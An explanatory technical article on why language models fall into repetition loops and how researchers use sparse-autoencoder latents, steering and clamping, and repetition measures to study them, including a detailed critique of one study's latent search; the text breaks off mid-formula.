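# Repetition latents in sparse autoencoders: finding them, steering with them and testing what they cause

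## Text loops, sparse autoencoders and steering

Repetition latents are components of a language model's internal activity that researchers have linked to repetitive text. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, sometimes fall into a loop, repeating the same word, phrase, sentence or passage without being asked to. As Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe in *DharmaOCR*, a looping model never produces the special token that ends a text, so it runs until it hits the operator's length limit, and in some cases a single looping request nearly doubles the computing time for a whole set of requests.

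Since 2025, researchers have looked for the mechanisms behind loops with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate parts, called latents. They turn single latents up or down and check whether loops start or stop. Two studies are central to this work. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched three fairly small open models (GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) for latents that make the output repetitive when amplified. "Repeat curse" is their name for the tendency of language models to repeat themselves unhelpfully. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues of the Qwen Team (2026) searched their own Qwen3 models for latents that grow more active as a loop goes on, and used them in training.

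### How a loop feeds itself

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the computation starts over with the longer text as input. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

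Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperatures close to zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.

Decoding rules that favor high-probability text are the most prone to loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Under beam search, the continuation reached the name of a Mexican university and kept repeating it: "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México". This phrase loop arose without any tampering with the model. Gemma-2-2B produced a word loop when Yao and colleagues amplified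 one of its latents and asked how physics expresses physical quantities. It wrote "period period period period", with an occasional "Period" or "periods". In another of their runs, amplifying a latent led to a passage loop, in which the model repeatedly copied the user's question, "Can an object have a negative distance traveled? Why or why not?", instead of answering it.

Loops persist because each repeat becomes part of the input for the next step. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by comparing a token's probability with and without an earlier copy of its sentence in the context, such as the probability of "oranges" after "I love" and after "I love oranges . I love". They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books, and strings of random tokens), repeated each sentence 100 times and ran the text through a model with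 750 million parameters. After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than at their first appearance. With further copies, the average probability rose with almost no dips until it reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.0.

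The climb in probability matters even when the decoding rule is random. Suppose a sentence has 13 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 on the next round. The chance of sampling the whole sentence again is 0.9¹³, about 25 percent, so the loop will probably break. At 0.99 per token, the chance is 88 percent.

Xu and colleagues found that the probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and higher with repetition than that of random strings, and that the effect was stronger for sentences that started with a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own greedy output. Still, Holtzman and colleagues saw the probability rise for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whether long or short, random or not. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) also reports the effect in speech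 models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the word "purple" was inserted into the context, the more often the models went on to say it.

Back-to-back repeats of a sentence are very rare in human writing (0.02 percent in the Wikipedia corpus that Xu and colleagues used), but a toy experiment in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models can learn to continue a repetition from very few examples. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to walk through a graph towards a goal, and made one training example in a thousand a walk that only went back and forth between two nodes. These examples barely changed the model's behaviour at the start of a walk. Once the model had gone back and forth for a while, though, the probability of doing so again rose towards 1, while it stayed roughly flat without those examples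 in training. The rare examples have this effect because they make up almost all the training data in which a long repetition has already occurred.

Self-reinforcement is a better explanation of why loops continue than of why they start. Pipis and colleagues treat it as a catalyst and attribute the start to steps that a model has failed to learn properly. For example, the training data might take a step forward with probability 0.7 and a step back to the beginning with probability 0.3. If the model cannot tell the right step forward from four wrong ones, it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14, while the easy step back keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding always goes back. Their tests on real models are consistent with this explanation. On problems from a school mathematics competition, a small reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers) looped in 30 percent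 of its greedy responses, compared with 4 percent for the larger model that had served as its teacher.

A latent that becomes active once a loop is running may be part of the mechanism that sustains the loop, or it may only detect the loop. In either case, it may have nothing to do with how the loop started.

Looping can be detected inside the model. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied loops in reasoning models with 700 problems chosen to provoke them. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the score of the leading token jumped suddenly when a loop began, while the entropy of the prediction (how widely it spreads over the possible tokens) fell towards zero. The internal state at a given word also became almost identical from one repetition to the next. Linear classifiers trained on those states distinguished looping from normal text with over 99 percent accuracy,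 but their accuracy is not evidence that the patterns they detect cause the loops. In loops of whole statements, the model repeated the same thought in different words before it began repeating text verbatim.

Repetition makes a model more likely to continue the pattern directly after it, but this self-reinforcement does not make the repeated word more likely everywhere. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) gave models up to 30 copies of a word and measured the word's probability at two positions. Directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off, as expected. One clause later, inside a new sentence, it peaked early and then fell as the number of copies increased. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability at this later position was 0.22 after three copies and 0.07 after thirty. All 13 models tested showed a decline of this kind.

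### The residual stream, neurons and heads

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into scores for the next token. In Qwen3-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 36 layers. If a researcher adds something to the vector partway through the stack, all later layers receive it.

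Before anyone tried latents, researchers had traced repetition to two kinds of component inside the layers, induction heads and repetition neurons. Induction heads are a type of attention head, the component that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Given "a b c d e c d e", an induction head looks back from the last "e" to the "c" that followed the previous "e", which makes the model more likely to write "c" next. Repetition neurons, named in *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), are single units in a layer's feed-forward network whose average activation is much higher after repetition starts than before.

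Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular. A single neuron would then respond slightly to many concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a method that recovers the directions should yield units that are easier to interpret, ideally including one that represents only repetition.

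Each latent's label has to be tested separately. For Templeton and colleagues to accept a label, the concept should be present whenever the latent is active, and changing the latent should change the model's behaviour accordingly. They found it harder to measure whether the latent responds to all the text that fits its label.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector h, here one from the residual stream, using a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, or features in many papers.

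The first half, the encoder, gives each latent i a score by multiplying h with a learned vector wᵢ and adding a learned constant cᵢ. An activation rule then decides which latents count. Yao and colleagues, like Templeton and colleagues, write the rule as ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + cᵢ) = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The number fᵢ(h) is the latent's activation at that token. The SAEs of *Qwen-Scope* use a Top-k rule instead, which keeps only the k largest activations, with k set to 50 or 100. For Qwen3-8B, at most 100 latents are active at each token, out of a dictionary of about 64,000, and each layer has its own dictionary.

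The second half, the decoder, adds up the active latents. Each has a decoder direction dᵢ, the vector it contributes, scaled by its activation; b is a constant vector that the SAE also learns:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make a loss small. In the version of Templeton and colleagues it has two parts:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. More active latents allow a better reconstruction but increase the penalty. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction, and still rebuild the same vector. A Top-k rule limits the number of active latents directly, so it needs no such penalty. Both central studies also mention an auxiliary loss,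 which the Qwen Team uses against "dead" latents that never become active. About 65 percent of the latents were dead in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had 34 million.

### An example with three dimensions

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to follow the steps. Let h = (2, 1, 0.2), and let the SAE have four latents. To keep the sums short, suppose that each encoder vector wᵢ equals the decoder direction dᵢ and that b is zero. (A real SAE learns the two sets of vectors separately.)

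| Latent | Direction dᵢ | Constant cᵢ | Score dᵢ · h + cᵢ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.5 | −0.06 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 are active. The decoder gives ĥ = 2 · (1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0). All four directions have length 1, so the loss for this vector is 0.2² + λ(2 + 1) = 0.04 + 3λ. A Top-k rule with k = 2 would keep the same two latents. With k = 1, it would keep only latent 1, and the copy would be (2, 0, 0).

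The copy misses something in either case. What it misses is the reconstruction error, or error term:

e = h − ĥ = (2, 1, 0.2) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0.2)

The error is small here, but it can be substantial in practice. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. The model computes with the full h, including the part the SAE misses, which complicates any claim that a particular latent causes a loop.

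### Steering and clamping

Suppose that latent 2 is the suspected repetition latent. The most common way to test it is steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream while the model generates:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the latent and a negative α suppresses it. (Yao and colleagues write the same formula with λ for α.) With α = 2, the example vector becomes (2, 3, 0.2). When the encoder is run on this new vector, latent 2 rises from 1 to 3, as intended, but latent 4, previously inactive, also activates at 1.14 because its direction partly overlaps with that of latent 2. A real dictionary has tens of thousands of overlapping directions, so such side effects are hard to rule out.

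Clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value v, whatever the text happens to be. To do that one adds only the difference between the target and the current activation:

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Written this way, clamping keeps the error term. A cruder version edits the activation, runs the decoder and passes on only the rebuilt vector, which loses the error. Clamping latent 2 to 2 would then give (2, 2, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0.2).

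Steering and clamping are easy to confuse because both can be described as turning a latent up or down. Their effects differ at a second token, where latent 2 is inactive.

| Operation on latent 2 | Token A: h = (2, 1, 0.2), activation 1 | Token B: h = (2, 0, 0.2), activation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with α = 2 | (2, 3, 0.2) | (2, 2, 0.2) |
| Clamp to 2 | (2, 2, 0.2) | (2, 2, 0.2) |
| Steer with α = −2 | (2, −1, 0.2) | (2, −2, 0.2) |
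| Clamp to 0 | (2, 0, 0.2) | (2, 0, 0.2) |

Steering shifts both tokens by the same amount and so preserves the difference between them, which clamping removes. The two methods differ most when the aim is to suppress a latent. Clamping to zero removes exactly what latent 2 contributed at token A and changes nothing at token B, where latent 2 was inactive. Steering with α = −2 subtracts more than latent 2 contributed at A and pushes B to a value that no setting of latent 2 could produce, because a latent's activation is never negative.

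Researchers often activate a neuron or latent by adding to its activation but suppress it by setting the activation to a fixed value. Hiraoka and Inui switched neurons on by adding 1.0 to the activation and off by setting it to 0.0. Yao and colleagues likewise amplify latents with the additive formula but suppress them by setting the activation to 0.01, so their suppression experiment is not the exact reverse of their amplification experiment. *Qwen-Scope* uses the additive formula in both directions, and a negative α affects every token it is applied to, including those where the latent was already inactive.

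## Building repetitive text and measuring repetition

A researcher who claims that turning up a latent makes a model loop needs a measure that is high for looping text and low for ordinary text. Yao and colleagues knew of no open dataset for testing such measures, so they made their own loops by copying parts of normal text and checked which of three measures changed most clearly.

### The test texts

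They took 1,000 samples from Orca-Chat, a collection of short questions and answers, and altered the answers to produce 5,500 texts. In 4,500 of these, a small group of tokens repeats. N is the number of tokens before the group, and M is the number of tokens in it:

t₁, …, t_N, [t_N+1, …, t_N+M], [t_N+1, …, t_N+M], …

With N = 3 and M = 2, "I like to drink tea in the garden" would become "I like to drink tea drink tea drink tea" and so on. N ran from 0 to 140 in steps of 10, M was 1, 2 or 5, and there were 100 texts for each of the 45 combinations. The paper does not give how many times the phrase was repeated. Each of the other 1,000 texts is a whole answer written out five times.

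No condition uses a single sentence as the repeated unit, which is a gap because models do get stuck repeating sentences. The longest unit short of the entire answer is five tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. Some answers may be only one sentence long, but the dataset doesn't separate them from the rest.

The artificial loops are also more uniform than real ones because every copy is exact. In one steered output that Yao and colleagues print, "traveled" changes to "travelled" partway through the loop. The dataset also has no benign repetition, such as an answer that quotes the question on request, so it can be used to test whether a measure separates loops from normal text, but not from quotation.

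### Three candidate measures

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so a 1-gram is a single token. The first measure is a weighted n-gram score. If fᵢ is the number of times that n-gram i occurs in the text, then

R = (Σ fᵢʷ over the n-grams with fᵢ > 1) / (Σ fᵢʷ over all n-grams)

With n = 1 and w = 1, this is the share of the text made up of tokens that occur more than once. A larger weight w makes the most frequent tokens count for more. The paper gives no value for w.

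The second measure, Self-BLEU, adapts a score from machine translation. It splits a text into n segments t₁, …, tₙ and finds, for each segment, the proportion p₁ of its words that also occur in the other segments. Then it takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ p₁(tᵢ)

The third is entropy, which is high when a text spreads evenly over many different tokens and zero when it consists of one token repeated. With pᵢ for the share of the text that token i takes up,

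H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ T

The division puts texts of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 1. Read literally, the paper's formula uses the number of *different* tokens instead of T. Five copies of a text contain the same tokens in the same proportions as one copy, so this formula would give both the same entropy. Yao and colleagues report that the entropy changed, so their code must compute something else. Their published examples fit if T is the total number of words.

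On the texts with five copies, the gap between repetitive and normal text was 0.95 for the n-gram score, 0.4 for entropy and 0.1 for Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU also varied by no more than 0.1 on the token loops as N changed. It probably varies so little because sentences on the same subject already share many words. Five exact copies should score 1, so a gap of 0.1 would put normal text at about 0.9. The other two measures did better on token loops. When a single token began to repeat only at position 140, the 1-gram score was still above 0.9, and the 1-gram entropy was about 0.6.

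Yao and colleagues chose the n-gram score with n = 1, which they call the repeat score, for two reasons. On the token loops, the 1-gram curve stood well apart from the curves for n = 2 to 5. On the five-copy texts, they considered the longer n-grams' scores for normal text too low for later analysis.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. In five copies of a text every n-gram occurs more than once, so the formula gives exactly 1 whatever n and w are. The gap is then 1 minus the score of normal text, and a lower score for normal text makes the gap *wider*. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, the work that Yao and colleagues cite for their n-gram score, provide figures on this point. They use a simpler formula without a weight:

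rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Human-written Wikipedia text had a rep-2 of 3.56 percent and a rep-4 of 0.28 percent. Text that a GPT-2 model produced by greedy decoding had a rep-2 of 47.05 percent and a rep-4 of 32.64 percent. The machine text therefore scored about 13 times as high on pairs of words and more than 100 times as high on runs of four. Low scores for normal text are an advantage for detecting loops but a drawback for grading mild repetition.

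### Three short texts worked by hand

The following texts each have 13 words. For simplicity, treat each word as one token and take w = 1.

- Word loop: "Inside the box we found gold gold gold gold gold gold gold gold"
- Recycled phrase: "Inside the box we found only gold coins gold coins gold coins gold"
- Ordinary list: "She packed the lamp and the rug and the clock and the chair"

In the word loop, "gold" occurs eight times and five other words occur once each. The 1-gram score is 8 / (8 + 5) = 0.62. For the entropy, "gold" contributes (8/13) · log₂(13/8) = 0.43, and the five single words together contribute (5/13) · log₂ 13 = 1.42. The sum is 1.85, and dividing it by log₂ 13 = 3.70 gives 0.50.

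In the recycled phrase, "gold" occurs four times, "coins" three times and six other words once each. The score is (4 + 3) / 13 = 0.54. The entropy is 0.52 for "gold", 0.49 for "coins" and 1.71 for the other words combined, for a total of 2.72, or 0.73 after the division.

The ordinary list has "the" four times, "and" three times and six other words once each. The recycled phrase has the same counts, so the calculation gives both texts the same score for any choice of w, even though the first is a good sentence and the second comes from a model stuck on "gold coins".

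| Measure | Word loop | Recycled phrase | Ordinary list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-gram score, w = 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1-gram score, w = 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| rep-1 (no weight) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3-gram score, w = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Longest earlier match at any point | 7 words | 5 words | 2 words |

The first four measures depend only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling a text leaves them unchanged. Counting three-word runs captures some of the word order. In the recycled phrase, "gold coins gold" occurs three times and "coins gold coins" twice, so together they account for 5 of the 11 three-word runs. No three-word run occurs more than once in the list.

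The measure in the last row follows word order even more closely. For each word, it uses the longest stretch ending there that has occurred earlier in the text. In the list, this stretch reaches "and the" before a new noun ends it, whereas in a loop it grows by one word with every word the model writes. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) uses the same property to stop loops during generation, by penalising tokens that would extend such a match. It criticises the standard remedies, which penalise tokens for having occurred before, for acting on the recurrence of tokens rather than on the sequence that makes up the loop, and the same criticism applies to the repeat score.

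### The threshold of 0.4

Yao and colleagues set a threshold of 0.4 on the continuous repeat score to decide whether amplifying a latent causes repetition. To choose the threshold, they randomly sampled 100 pairs of texts, judged by eye whether the generated text was repetitive, and computed the repeat score of the texts they had marked "Yes".

Yao and colleagues don't explain how those scores led to the threshold of 0.4. They also don't report how many texts they marked "Yes", or how many of the others scored above the threshold. Of the four cases they print, the "period period period" text scored 0.54 and got a "Yes", and the others scored 0.35, 0.21 and 0.07 and got a "No". Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.54 would fit these four equally well. The "No" for the text that scored 0.35 is odd, since it contains the same plea twice in a row, word for word: "dear god please help me! I am so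 confused about this!" The dataset lacks this kind of sentence-level repetition.

A fixed threshold is also harder to reach in some models than in others. Without any steering, GPT2-small's answers to questions that ask for a list already scored 0.35 to 0.37 on average, so a latent had to raise the score by only a few hundredths to pass. Llama-3.1-8B started lower, averaging 0.15 to 0.19 on simple factual questions. The paper acknowledges that a different threshold could produce a different set of repetition latents.

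The published scores also don't all seem to come from the same formula. One printed example, an answer about Lagrange's mean value theorem, has 35 words, and only "the" occurs twice. Its printed score is 0.028571, which is 1/35, the value of the unweighted rep-1. The weighted formula would give at least 1/34, or 0.0294, for any w of zero or more. But rep-1 can't produce the gap of 0.95 on the five-copy texts, because copying a text five times divides the proportion of distinct words by five, which raises rep-1 by at most 0.8.

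It is unclear which version of the formula the 0.4 threshold applies to, and this could affect the results. The ordinary list above scores 0.54 with the weighted formula at w = 1 and 0.38 without weights, so it would count as repetitive only with the weighted formula. Anyone reproducing the selection of latents should check the code for the formula, the weight and how it splits text into tokens.

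### Counting responses that loop

*Qwen-Scope* measures something different. Its repeat ratio is the share of sampled responses that show endless repetition:

repeat ratio = (responses with endless repetition) / (all responses)

The Qwen Team measure repetition in responses to about 10,000 held-out prompts and track it while training a model to avoid loops. They classify each response as looping or not, so a response that merely uses "the" often doesn't count as repetitive.

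The average repeat score is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 responses loop and score 0.9 each, while the rest score 0.2. The average is 0.207. Eliminating every loop would lower it to 0.2, a change that slightly wordier answers could easily hide. The repeat ratio would fall from 1 percent to zero, but estimating it precisely takes many prompts. At a true rate of 1 percent, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 responses and 1 percentage point with 100.

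*Qwen-Scope* doesn't state the rule by which a response counts as endless. A reasonable rule would require that the response reached the length limit and that its final stretch consists of several copies of the same unit. Both conditions are needed, because the first alone would also catch long answers that the limit cut short, and the second alone would catch a model that repeats something on request and then stops. Even with both, the ratio depends on the length limit, because a higher limit gives more responses time to start looping.

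### Choosing a measure

The repeat ratio is the better measure of whether a change to a model stops its loops, provided that the researcher publishes the detection rule. The repeat score and entropy are more useful for measuring small changes in vocabulary, such as when a steered answer uses fewer different words without getting stuck in a loop. Texts compared on these two measures should have the same length and come from the same prompts, because common words recur more in longer texts and raise the score of normal writing.

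Identifying *what* is repeating requires a measure that accounts for word order. Matching runs of three or four words will separate most loops from ordinary lists. The distance back to the earlier match gives the length of the repeated unit, which is one word in the "gold" loop, two in the "gold coins" loop, and perhaps twenty for a sentence. Li and colleagues also compute the share of words that already occurred in the previous 16 words. That works for short loops, but if the repeated unit is longer than 16 words, the window doesn't reach the previous copy.

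None of these measures can identify benign repetition from the response alone. If the user asked for a sentence ten times, ten copies are the right answer, so somebody has to compare the response with the prompt. The measures also all fail to detect loops in which a model restates the same idea in new words.

A low repetition score also doesn't mean the text is good. Thirteen different words picked at random would get a repeat score of 0 and an entropy of 1, the best possible values. Li and colleagues therefore report perplexity alongside their repetition measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and it rises if the model has stopped repeating itself only because its output has become random.

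## Finding latents by what happens when they are amplified

Yao and colleagues used the repeat score to search for latents. Each layer has tens of thousands of latents to test, so they first narrowed the search to two layers per model. They then amplified the latents in those layers one at a time, had the model answer questions, and kept each latent whose answers scored 0.4 or more. This output-based selection depends only on what the model writes when a latent is amplified, so it can include latents that are not active in the loops the model falls into on its own.

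### Choosing the layers

The scores that a model computes for the possible next tokens are called logits. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit of token v is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector h with a learned output vector uᵥ. The gap between the logits of two tokens A and B is then

logit(A) − logit(B) = (u_A − u_B) · h

Yao and colleagues let A be a token that continues a repetition and B one that doesn't. They computed this dot product at every layer, using the residual stream at that layer in place of the final vector, and chose the layers where it was largest.

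The residual stream is a running sum, so a late layer can have a large value without having added anything. If the dot product is 0, 1, 4 and 4 after four successive layers, the fourth layer ties for the highest value although it contributed nothing. The paper refers to each layer's contribution, but its formula uses "the residual activation", which could mean either the running sum or the layer's own update.

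The paper also defines repetition in two ways. In the main text, the right answer repeats the last token, as in "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", where "Jack" is right and "Jackson" is wrong. But the right answer doesn't repeat the last token in any of the eight templates that Yao and colleagues used, which are listed in the appendix. After "Work done is energy is energy is", for example, the right answer is "energy". Another template consists of "Time is always measured in seconds" twice, followed by "Time is always", where "measured" is right and "limited" is wrong. All eight test whether the model copies an earlier pattern, which is what induction heads do.

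In two templates, the wrong answer also continues an earlier pattern. One contains "is a scalar" once and "is a speed" twice, then ends in "is a". A model that answers "scalar" is also copying, but from the phrase that appears less often.

The ranking therefore measures pattern copying in general. Pattern copying is relevant to loops, especially loops of phrases and sentences, but a model also needs it for benign repetition. The top-ranked layers were 9 and 11 in GPT2-small, 22 and 24 in Gemma-2-2B, and 24 and 29 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yao and colleagues call these intermediate and final layers, but all six are in the last third of their respective models.

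### Amplifying every latent

For each model, Yao and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained. These have about 25,000 latents per layer for GPT2-small, 16,000 for Gemma-2-2B and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from three sets: academic questions with short answers, everyday factual questions, and enumeration questions such as "List types of cheese". They made the enumeration set by having Llama-3.1-8B write 5,000 questions and cutting these down to 500. Many of these questions already contain the start of an answer for the model to continue, and one lists Algeria twice: "List countries in Africa starting with 'A': Algeria, Angola, Algeria?"

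The paper gives the strength of the amplification as "1.5-2 times the original activation level" in one place and as a coefficient of 2 in another. The 2 is probably a multiple of some activation, because a literal coefficient of 2 would be tiny in Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual vector in the instruction-tuned versions of two of these models and found about 772 in Gemma-2-2B (at layer 20) and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B (at layer 19). Adding a direction of length 1 with a coefficient of 2 would change the Llama vector by about 6 percent and the Gemma vector by about a quarter of a percent, which seems too little to make Gemma write "period period period". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of up to 400 for Gemma and up to 10 for Llama.

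But the paper doesn't specify which activation. It can't be the latent's activation at the current token, because most latents are inactive at most tokens, and multiplying an activation of zero has no effect. If it is each latent's typical activation, latents that tend to be strongly active get a larger push than other latents at the same coefficient. This matters for the comparison with random latents below.

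### The latents that passed

Yao and colleagues list the latents that passed for each layer and each set of questions, with 10 to 14 in each list. Together, the lists contain 164 different latents. The following counts come from comparing the latents' index numbers across the lists.

| Model and layer | Different latents | In all three question sets | In two sets | In one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
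| GPT2-small, 9 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 28 |
| GPT2-small, 11 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 26 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 164 | 11 | 19 | 134 |

The search picks up a stable property of some latents, since chance can't explain the 30 that recur. Two random draws of a dozen latents each from a dictionary of 16,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of sharing even one latent.

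The evidence for the other 134 latents is weaker. Of the 68 that passed on everyday questions, only 19 also passed on enumeration questions. This is odd because the unsteered score is highest on enumeration questions in every layer, so a latent that raises the score on everyday questions from about 0.2 to 0.4 should usually manage the smaller increase needed to reach 0.4 on enumeration questions. One possible explanation is that each latent's score is based on only a few answers and so depends heavily on which questions came up. The paper doesn't say how many questions it used per latent.

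The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents with short descriptions. A language model usually writes each description after seeing the text on which the latent is most active. Of the 11 latents that passed on all three sets, five have labels about names, three about dates or periods of time, and three about numbers or mathematics. Yao and colleagues find the same three themes among all the latents that recur, and conclude that names are the most likely to cause repetition. The labels of the latents that passed only once are more varied and include craft beer, Wi-Fi and waste disposal. The label of Gemma's latent 14512 is about rugby players in one list and modal verbs in another, so at least one entry must be wrong.

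None of the 164 labels mentions repetition, but the latents could still play a role in loops, because the labels describe the text on which a latent is active, not its effect on the output. The conclusion about names needs a comparison with the labels of all latents in the same layer, which the paper doesn't make. Names, dates and numbers are common in any large body of text, and many of an SAE's latents may well respond to them. If a third of all latents in a layer had labels about names, finding the same share among the repetition latents wouldn't link names to repetition.

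### Amplifying them together

Next, Yao and colleagues amplified the most influential 10 percent of a layer's latents, then the top 20 percent, the top 50 percent and all of them. For comparison, they amplified the same number of randomly chosen "common features", which they define as latents that scored below 0.4 in the search. The table gives the average repeat scores.

| Model and layer | Enumeration: unsteered | Random latents, all | Repetition latents, top 10% | Repetition latents, all | Everyday: unsteered | Repetition latents, all |
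|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| GPT2-small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

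On enumeration questions, the score roughly doubled in GPT2-small and more than doubled in the other two models, while random latents changed it by at most 0.04. In every layer, the top 10 percent of latents, which may be only one to three, account for more than half of the total rise. The academic questions gave results in between, with final scores from 0.45 to 0.58.

Yao and colleagues chose the latents because amplifying them gave a high repeat score, then tested them by amplifying them again and measuring the same score. The score was high again, which shows that the effect can be reproduced, at least on questions from the same sets. It is not independent evidence that the latents have anything to do with repetition.

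Even as a test of reproducibility, the results are mixed. Every latent on the lists had scored at least 0.4 when amplified alone. But when Yao and colleagues amplified the strongest 10 percent in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on everyday questions was only 0.36, and amplifying all the latents together gave 0.39. Selecting latents by a noisy score typically causes a drop like this. Some latents pass because they happened to get questions that produced repetitive answers, and their scores fall on a second test.

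Random latents barely changed the score when amplified at the same coefficient, which supports the result. Their low scores are partly due to selection, because they were drawn from latents that had already scored below 0.4. But if the search covered every latent, this selection made little difference, since more than 99.9 percent of latents scored below 0.4 and a fully random draw would have given almost the same group. The comparison shows that amplifying an arbitrary latent at this strength usually leaves the output about as repetitive as before.

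More seriously, the two groups may have received pushes of different sizes. The coefficient is uncertain, and the size of the push also depends on how much the directions in a group overlap. Ten perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a push of length √10 ≈ 3.2. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.3, the length is √(10 + 90 × 0.3) ≈ 6.1, almost twice as long. Latents that share a theme such as names may well overlap more than random ones do. The paper reports neither the overlaps nor the total size of the push.

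### Why strong steering causes loops

Amplifying a latent can produce a loop even if the latent has no connection with repetition. Steering adds the same vector αd at every step, and if one ignores the layers that follow, its effect on the logits is easy to calculate:

logit of v after steering = uᵥ · h + α (uᵥ · d)

The first term changes with the context, and the second is the same at every step. Suppose that the context favours "the" over "hair" by 12 points at some step, and that each unit of α raises "hair" by 0.05 points relative to "the". At α = 100, "hair" gains 5 points and still scores lower than "the". At α = 300, it gains 15 points and scores higher, and at later steps it will outscore any token that the context favours over it by less than 15 points. The model then repeats "hair" because the steering promotes it at every step, and the self-reinforcement effect makes the loop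 even harder to leave.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran into this problem while trying to improve arithmetic. Xie looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active at the end of a prompt with worked examples but not without them, and steered with one of these. At a constant coefficient of 600, the model wrote "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy was to let the strength fall with each generated token t:

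αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

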